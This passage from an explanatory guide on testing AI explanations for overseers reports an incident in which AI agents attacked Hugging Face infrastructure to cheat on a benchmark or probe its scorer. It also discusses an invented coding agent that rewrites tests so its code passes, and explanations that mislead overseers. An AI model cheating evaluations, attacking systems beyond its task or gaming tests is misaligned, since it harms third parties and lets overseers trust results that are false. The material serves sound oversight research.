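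The two reports differ on that question. OpenAI says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July, saying that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important.

OpenAI offers good evidence about what led the agents to look for a way to cheat. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. But we can't tell from these figures whether an agent wants a solution or wants to know about the scorer, because an impossible task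 could lead to either.

METR's evidence relates more directly to the agents' goals. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Information about the scorer would therefore have been much more useful to them than a stolen answer.

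METR also had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals, with several labels allowed per agent. The labels mentioned the scorer for 97 agents, and solutions or records of other agents' work for 89. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

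METR acknowledges that these figures are weak. Its staff didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they often found the two motives hard to tell apart. For the analysis they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The sample also covers only agents that joined on 11 July, so it offers little evidence about why the first ones started looking for a way into Hugging Face two days earlier.

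The agents' written reasoning may not have caused what they did. To test that, someone would have to rerun the agents with a different belief about the scorer and see whether they still attacked. METR had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

"They did it to fool the scorer" states a purpose, so the rule about purposes applies. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never checked how the agents had obtained their answers, so such a check can't have caused their behaviour, though their belief in one could have. METR traces that belief to their reading of the published paper on ExploitGym.

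Training is another possible cause. METR's investigation did not cover it, and The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI did look at training. It found cases where models were rewarded for cheating or for breaking out of a task's limits, and such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. This makes training a plausible cause, but we can't tell from a rising rate how much of the later behaviour training produced.

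In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is useful for preventing a repeat. But it doesn't show that the agents attacked because they lacked those instructions and software, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it.

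The dispute about motive matters for some decisions. If the agents mainly wanted solutions, keeping solutions out of their reach should help. If they mainly wanted to know about the scorer, it might help more to tell them truthfully how it works. Both reports, however, name impossible tasks as something that drove the agents to look for ways around the test, so an overseer has good reason to remove such tasks without waiting for the dispute to end. A short account for her might read:

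> Agents that faced tasks they couldn't solve looked for ways to cheat. Judging by their written reasoning, many wanted to know how the scorer worked, and many also wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. Nobody has confirmed by experiment which of these led them to attack Hugging Face. Similar behaviour had become more common during training, but we don't know how much training contributed.

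## Testing whether the explanation lets people predict the model

The false account of `randomNum` was pleasant to read, and only the what-if questions showed that it was wrong. A writer can ask her readers such questions before anyone acts on her account. She changes the model's input, asks them to predict what the model will do, and compares their predictions with what it does. Simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader make these predictions.

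Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to test language models' free-text explanations on changed inputs, though they credit the general idea to earlier researchers. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't often eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how the model behaves.

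### Predicting twice

The full test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester changes the question.
3. A reader sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The reader sees the explanation too, and predicts again.
5. The tester gives the model the changed question and marks both predictions.

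Chen and colleagues skipped the third step. With explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, predictions were right about 80% of the time when there were two possible answers, which they considered low. But that figure doesn't show how many predictions would have been right anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the gain, as Peter Hase and colleagues had done in 2020:

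raw gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = raw gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

For the open model Qwen 3 32B, predictions were right 71.18% of the time without its explanations and 81.44% with them, a gain of 10.26 percentage points. Without the explanations, 28.82% of the predictions were wrong, so the normalised gain, which is the net share of those errors that the explanations removed, is 10.26 / 28.82, or about 36%.

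A reader who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, and the normalised figure adjusts for this. It becomes unreliable when the reader's starting accuracy is close to 100%, because a few lucky guesses can then make up a large share of the possible gain. A tester should report both accuracies.

An explanation can also score well by covering very little, because Chen and colleagues score it only on the questions it settles. Given that pigs are omnivores, "omnivores can use chopsticks" settles whether pigs can use chopsticks, but "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't. They add a second measure, generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation settles, so broader explanations that settle more varied questions score higher. If an explanation settles only two questions, and they share three of their six distinct content words, their similarity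 is 0.5 and so is the explanation's generality.

They also found that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions, so a writer can't replace the prediction test by asking readers whether her explanation convinced them.

### Patients, employees and trolleys

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of models' own explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets, most of which describe a person by a short list of features. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease, explain why, and then decide about another patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. Five language models, four of them among the 18, predicted the second decision.

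Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions of the models' behaviour. The raw gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Much of that help did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The average normalised gain for each family was 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained with the substitutes. The substitutes may have helped because models that agree about a patient share the same reasons, or because any sensible discussion of heart disease helps a predictor.

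The explanations also made the predictors less likely to predict a change when the model's answer had stayed the same. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. A simple warning against expecting changes might have achieved some of this reduction.

Some results were much worse than the averages. On moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit, the normalised gain was only 6%, and for one Gemma model it was −30%, meaning that model's explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

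In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", though some of the predictors may already have been wrong before reading them.

### No gain from reading the activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the same idea to test tools that read a model's activations. Their CHIVE investigations had produced claims that a certain prompt edit would change the model's behaviour, and measurements of which claims were true. A language model read the conversation and predicted how likely each claim was to be true. In other runs, it could also consult one tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into features with short labels.

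The table gives each predictor's AUC for separating true claims from false ones, across 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

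No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers tried more tool calls, more word positions and different instructions, but none of these helped.

One likely reason is that the tools' output seldom connects a cause to an effect. In one subset, 479 claims concerned edits that changed the behaviour. An AI judge searched the autoencoder descriptions that the predictor had requested for an explicit statement that the edited factor caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of these claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions at every word position raised this to only 1.2%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the factor and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess whether the factor caused the behaviour.

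Opus 4.8 often guessed that none of the edits mattered. With the autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, such as xqc. Given these descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without them, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

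### Training a model to explain itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on the written explanations from their investigations, so that each could explain its own odd behaviour. The models' explanations did not help predictors before this training, but afterwards they helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest predict less accurately. The trained models' explanations contained confident, specific claims about what an edit would do, and these were often wrong. A strong predictor could do better by reading the conversation.

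Training worked better on a narrower task, in which the models answered yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both learned to predict this about as well as Opus 4.8. The skill is useful, but a yes-or-no prediction doesn't explain the behaviour, and making it may not involve self-knowledge. In a separate comparison, two small models trained on the same data each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own.

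### Human readers and different kinds of explanation

Nearly all these readers were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants predicted GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

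The participants' notes suggest that they predicted well when the new question depended on a criterion stated in the explanation, and badly when they focused on a detail that made no difference to the model. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

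Language models gained far more from the explanations in this study, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may come from answering more often, since the models could decline to predict when they thought they had too little information. Neither model gained clearly more from chains of thought than from explanations written after the answer.

A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared more kinds of explanation and used only language models as readers. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the reader had to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

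| What the reader received | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential parts of the passage, reworded fluently by a language model | about 2 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1 to 1 |

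Fluent wording added nothing here, and a quoted sentence in a fixed template worked much better. The advantage of the chain of thought is harder to interpret. Llama's reasoning improved the reader's predictions of Llama by 24 points and of the other two models by 18 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which would help with predicting any model. In one example, the reasoning stated that the passage didn't mention the institution the new question asked about, which revealed the answer.

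On Mayne and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, Qwen models' explanations helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought did. The chains of thought were more than five times as long as the explanations, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts. No kind of explanation seems to be best for every task.

### Why the results differ

The tasks differ in how many possible causes a reader has to consider. When an input is a list of ten features, an explanation that names the two or three that mattered answers most of the questions a tester can ask. Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviours in open-ended conversations, where the cause could be almost any phrase, so an explanation can be partly right and still not cover the edit being tested.

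How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader's ability. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the three weaker predictors started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 or 12 points, while the two stronger ones started at 78% to 79% and gained about 5. Karvonen and colleagues used frontier models as predictors. These had less to learn from an explanation, and a bad one could lower their accuracy more.

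Whether somebody planted the behaviour also matters for tools that read activations. These tools had done well on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret word or a motive. Such training tends to leave something unusual in the activations that an auditor can look for, such as a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is more often an ordinary part of the prompt. The auditor can already see that part and needs to know whether it affected the behaviour.

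Karvonen and colleagues don't conclude that the tools are useless. Their test covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and anyone who can make that edit can observe its effect without the tools. Overseers need the tools most when no prompt edit can isolate the cause, for example to learn whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. Failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for these harder ones, but doesn't prove that the tools will fail on them too.

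### Good predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation of a model can pass a simulatability test even if it misstates what caused the model's behaviour. Similarly, someone who believes that a barometer's needle causes storms will predict storms quite well until somebody moves the needle by hand.

In one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. If a tester had only swapped shows further down the list, a reader who believed the model chose the show because it was famous would probably have predicted its answers correctly, and the explanation would have scored highly.

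An explanation can also be accurate without helping people predict the model. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model's raw weights describe it perfectly, but nobody can use them to predict its answers.

A language model's score is also a poor guide to what an overseer will understand. In Hong and Roth's study with human participants, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, when chance would give roughly 50%. Chen and colleagues found higher agreement on factual questions, where GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. But those people had passed an entrance exam and were asked to judge what an explanation implied. A writer can use a language model to reject poor drafts, but she still needs to test the final version on people like its intended reader.

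### A short test for an overseer

The coding agent in the invented example rewrites tests because its code keeps failing them on hard tasks. It also writes longer reasoning on hard tasks, but that doesn't cause the rewriting. A reader could misunderstand this in at least two ways. She might think the agent rewrote the tests first and then failed its own new versions, which reverses cause and effect. Or she might think long reasoning leads it to rewrite tests, when both happen because the tasks are hard.

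To check for both mistakes, the tester can offer four answers to each question: more, less, no clear change, or can't tell.

| Question | What happens (invented) | Reader who thinks rewriting causes the failures | Reader who thinks long reasoning causes rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent rewrite tests on hard tasks, compared with easy ones? | More | More | More |
| How often has it rewritten tests in runs with long reasoning, compared with short? | More | More | More |
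| If we make the test files read-only, on how many hard tasks will its code fail at least once? | No clear change | Less | No clear change |
| If we supply working code for hard tasks, so that it passes at once, how often will it try to rewrite tests? | Less | No clear change | Can't tell |
| If we cap the length of its reasoning, how often will it rewrite tests? | No clear change | No clear change | Less |
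| If we make it reason at length on easy tasks, how often will it rewrite tests? | No clear change | No clear change | More |

All three readers get the first two questions right, because those are only about what tends to occur together. Someone who had the causes backwards would pass a test made up of such questions. The other four are about what happens when somebody intervenes. The reader who thinks rewriting causes the failures gets two of them wrong, and the reader who blames long reasoning gets three wrong.

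A tester can build a similar test for another behaviour as follows:

1. List the wrong causal graphs a reader might form, including each important arrow turned round.
2. For each wrong graph, find a change about which it gives a different answer from the right one. Include some changes that make no difference, so that a reader who always expects an effect can't do well.
3. Make each change, run the model enough times to rule out chance, and record what happens.
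4. Question the overseer before she reads the account and again afterwards. Use new questions of the same kind the second time, since the first set may tell her what to look for.
5. Mark the questions about direction separately.

The last step matters because an overseer can score well overall and still have cause and effect backwards. Suppose she answers 6 of 12 questions correctly before reading the explanation and 9 afterwards, a raw gain of 25 percentage points and a normalised gain of 50%. If her three remaining mistakes all come from thinking that rewritten tests cause the failures, she may well make the test files read-only and expect the agent's code to improve.

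The tester should also compare each wrong answer with what the account implies. If the overseer's answer contradicts the account, she has misread it, and the writer should state the direction more clearly. If her answer follows from the account and the model did something else, the account is wrong, and the writer has to go back to the experiments.

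## How convenient explanations mislead overseers

When an explanation of a model's behaviour misleads an overseer, the writer usually didn't intend it to. She may have left out a cause to spare someone's feelings, or kept whichever draft her readers liked best. Such an explanation is easy to accept but may lead the overseer to the wrong repair.

### Sparing the reader

In *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra et al., 2025), participants played a doctor whose patient wants to know why he has a fatal disease. Its two possible causes are a virus that nobody can avoid and heavy drinking in youth. Safe limits for alcohol vary from person to person, so only the doctor can tell whether the patient drank too much. Each participant saw six patients, who differed in what had made them ill and in whether they were at peace with their past choices or prone to regret them. For each patient, the participant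 chose whether to mention the virus, the drinking, both or neither, and could say only true things.

The researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had taken the patient's temperament into account, and labelled those who said yes "tactful" and the rest "candid". Nobody had told the participants to be kind or frank. The groups were about the same size. Tactful participants told patients about both factors 56.6% of the time, and candid ones 84.3%.

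Because the participants classified themselves, the two groups may have differed in other ways too. But the tactful participants also varied their answers from patient to patient. They usually mentioned only the virus when a heavy drinker with the virus was prone to regret, but usually mentioned the drinking as well when he was at peace with his past. The researchers had chosen each patient's temperament, so temperament probably did cause these participants to leave out the drinking.

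"You had the virus" is true but can leave the patient with a false belief. In the researchers' model, the chance of the disease is 25% with either the virus or heavy drinking and 50% with both. Suppose the patient starts out thinking that each factor has a 10% chance of applying to him (an invented figure). Once he falls ill, he should put the chance that he drank too much at 55%. When he hears about the virus, which could have caused the illness by itself, that chance drops to 18%, even if he did drink too much.

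This may carry over only partly to AI oversight. The researchers told participants that the patients had only days to live and had long since stopped drinking, so the explanation couldn't affect what anyone did next. There is a decent case for tact in that situation, but an overseer reads an explanation to decide something, and the omitted cause may be the one she could change. The size of the effect may not carry over either. When the researchers replaced alcohol with milk, the tactful group seemed to give regret less weight, and the effect was no longer statistically clear.

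Overseers can have regrets too. The developer of the recruitment tool chose to train it on the company's past hiring decisions. A colleague who wants to spare her feelings might tell her only that "the model marks down career breaks", and she might then retrain it on the same data. It would be safer to name the data and add that using them had seemed reasonable at the time. Tact can also backfire. Collins and colleagues point out that a patient who notices a doctor avoiding the subject of alcohol may conclude that the disease was his own fault.

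### Winning agreement

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. An explanation can encourage this even when nobody tried to make it persuasive.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people each make 20 decisions, such as whether a student would pass a class, with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made no clear difference to how often people were right, but people followed the advice more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because readers didn't find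 it convincing. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't improve because agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

An overseer's accuracy can improve while her oversight gets worse. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and explanations raise the share of right answers she accepts from 80% to 90% and the share of wrong answers she accepts from 40% to 60%. She now judges 85% of the answers correctly, up from 78%, but she accepts six wrong answers instead of four. Since her job is to catch wrong answers, tests of explanations should report the two acceptance rates separately.

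Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did report both. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

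| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| R1's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| An explanation arguing that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 72% |

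Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a weaker claim. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. All the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers were smaller than that. R1's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers in the group that saw no explanation.

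More troublingly, readers rated the one-sided explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and R1's own reasoning the least helpful. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those explanations independently of R1's reasoning. Readers may have been rating how well they could follow the argument. An overseer who made the same mistake would prefer an account from a model that had no part in the decision.

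In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025, but also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies.

Models can also produce persuasive explanations for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), models asked to explain a wrong answer often reframed the question or selected details that favoured the answer. A reader who checks each detail may find nothing false and still accept the wrong answer.

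### Feeling that one understands

Technical explanations often come as charts, such as plots of SHAP scores. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the effect of having a language model put seven kinds of chart into words. On a five-point scale, people's sense of understanding rose by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. Those with less experience of such charts gained more, and the extra trust seemed to come from the feeling of understanding. These are ratings of how people felt, so they don't show whether anyone understood the model better.

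People are poor judges of their own understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail. In a later experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues, people who had seen explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Similarly, the participants in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Before approving anything, an overseer can try explaining the mechanism aloud to a colleague without looking at the text.

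### Selecting for approval

A company with several drafts of an explanation may show them to readers and keep the one they rate highest. But Jacovi and Goldberg warned that such ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Kim and colleagues note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that even developers find faithfulness extremely difficult to evaluate. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Manasi Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw only unfaithful explanations found them as trustworthy as other users, who saw only genuine explanations, found theirs.

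Selecting explanations by readers' ratings can make them less faithful, because a faithful explanation has to give the real causes, however dull or embarrassing, while an unfaithful one can contain whatever readers like. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts are faithful, and readers approve 60% of the faithful drafts and 80% of the unfaithful ones. They approve 18 faithful drafts and 56 unfaithful ones, so the faithful share falls from 30% to 24%. If a developer repeatedly trains a model to write more drafts like the approved ones, the share falls to about 9% after five rounds. These figures are invented, but the share will fall whenever readers approve unfaithful drafts more often than faithful ones.

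Developers do something similar when they train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied how this affects a small Llama model's explanations. In one task, they told the model to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker, without relying on job stereotypes. They also replaced the job with a neutral word such as "person" to see how much the job had influenced the choice.

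When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share of stereotypical choices rose from 57% to 72%. The job's influence, measured against the neutral word, grew from about 8 points to 21. But the share of explanations that mentioned relying on the job rose only from 23% to 30%.

The researchers then trained the model on the reward model's preferences. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model made the stereotypical choice only when the sentence included the job and the explanation omitted this. The share of unfaithful explanations rose from 14% to 21% with one reward model but barely changed with another, so the harm depends on what the reward model rewards.

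As a remedy, the researchers ran an intervention before asking for a rating. They removed the job, and if the model's choice changed, they added a sentence to the original answer saying that the model had relied on stereotypes. The reward model could then give such answers lower scores. In models trained on these new ratings, 7% to 12% of the explanations were unfaithful. The remedy worked less well in a second task, where the model had instructions to ignore the solutions to mathematics problems but could copy them. Both tasks were artificial, and the researchers knew which factor to remove. Still, people who choose between drafts can test the causal claims first and let readers choose only among the drafts that pass.

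A better-known study is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards designed to reflect human judgement. They reported that people then approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't question the general claim that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

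An explanation can win approval for a model just by leaving out what readers would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this in *How do I fool you?* with 41 law students and a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. Only 9% of those who saw the model itself would trust it enough to use it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that mentioned defendants' criminal records but left out race and gender. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

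The misleading explanation agreed with the model's decisions in 98% of cases, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. It would therefore have passed a test of how well it predicted the model's decisions in ordinary cases. The researchers had also warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently didn't prevent people from being misled.

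### When explanations help

Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and an AI system's answers. People who saw only the answers were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw explanations from a language model were right 72.5% of the time. The explanations led people to accept more of the right answers (89% instead of 63%) and correct more of the wrong ones (48% instead of 28%). The figures imply that the AI system was right on about 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than the system.

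An LSAT question generally contains everything needed to answer it, which may be why the explanations worked so well. A reader can check each step of the argument against the text, which isn't possible with a prediction about whether a stranger will pass a class.

A short extract from the evidence can also be safer than a short verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. They did about as well with a few relevant passages as with the whole text, and they worked faster. A language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also saved time, but people relied on it too much and became less accurate.

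These studies mostly concern whether an answer is right, which is easier to check than what caused it. A recruiter can see that an application contains a career break, but not whether the break lowered the score. The recruiter can easily check that claim only if the explanation includes the result of an experiment that tests it.

Giving the overseer every detail doesn't solve the problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may still be too technical for anyone to act on. Deng and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people more of a model's workings didn't necessarily help them detect its errors, and too much detail may even have made them worse at it. An overseer who receives 40 pages of attribution graphs may approve the model because she can't find anything to object to. A plain retelling can work better.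 Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Martens and colleagues in which turning SHAP scores into short stories greatly improved people's tested understanding of a model.

### Signs of a convenient explanation

Suppose an overseer receives this report about the coding agent:

> The agent rewrote the tests because it wanted to please the user. As the team had suspected, the cause was a line in its instructions about keeping users happy. We have removed that line.

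The report is clear, and it may be correct. But it has five features that should make her ask for more.

| Sign | In this report | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A single cause | One line in the instructions accounts for everything | How often does the agent still rewrite tests without that line? |
| No failed hypotheses | The writer mentions no other explanation | What else did you test, and which result ruled it out? |
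| No stated intervention | The team removed the line, but the report gives no counts | What did you change, over how many runs, and how far did the rate move? |
| Reasons that match the reader's prior view | "As the team had suspected" | What result would have proved the team wrong, and did you look for it? |
| A purpose in place of a cause | "It wanted to please the user" | What in the instructions or the training produced that behaviour, and how do you know? |

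An honest account can show any of these signs. A notice for an operator may have room for only one cause, and a reader's first guess is sometimes right, as Ben's was about the hint. A good writer can supply the answers from her notes in a few minutes.

A writer can also remove the signs without improving the evidence, for instance by adding a hypothesis that nobody seriously tested. The overseer should therefore ask for the result that ruled out the hypothesis and look at the numbers, because an investigator can call an idea refuted too soon, as the AI agent did with `randomNum`.

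Asking questions does seem to help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to be sure. If the writer of the report on the coding agent has no counts, the overseer can ask the team to put the line back in a test copy and see how often the agent rewrites the tests with and without it.
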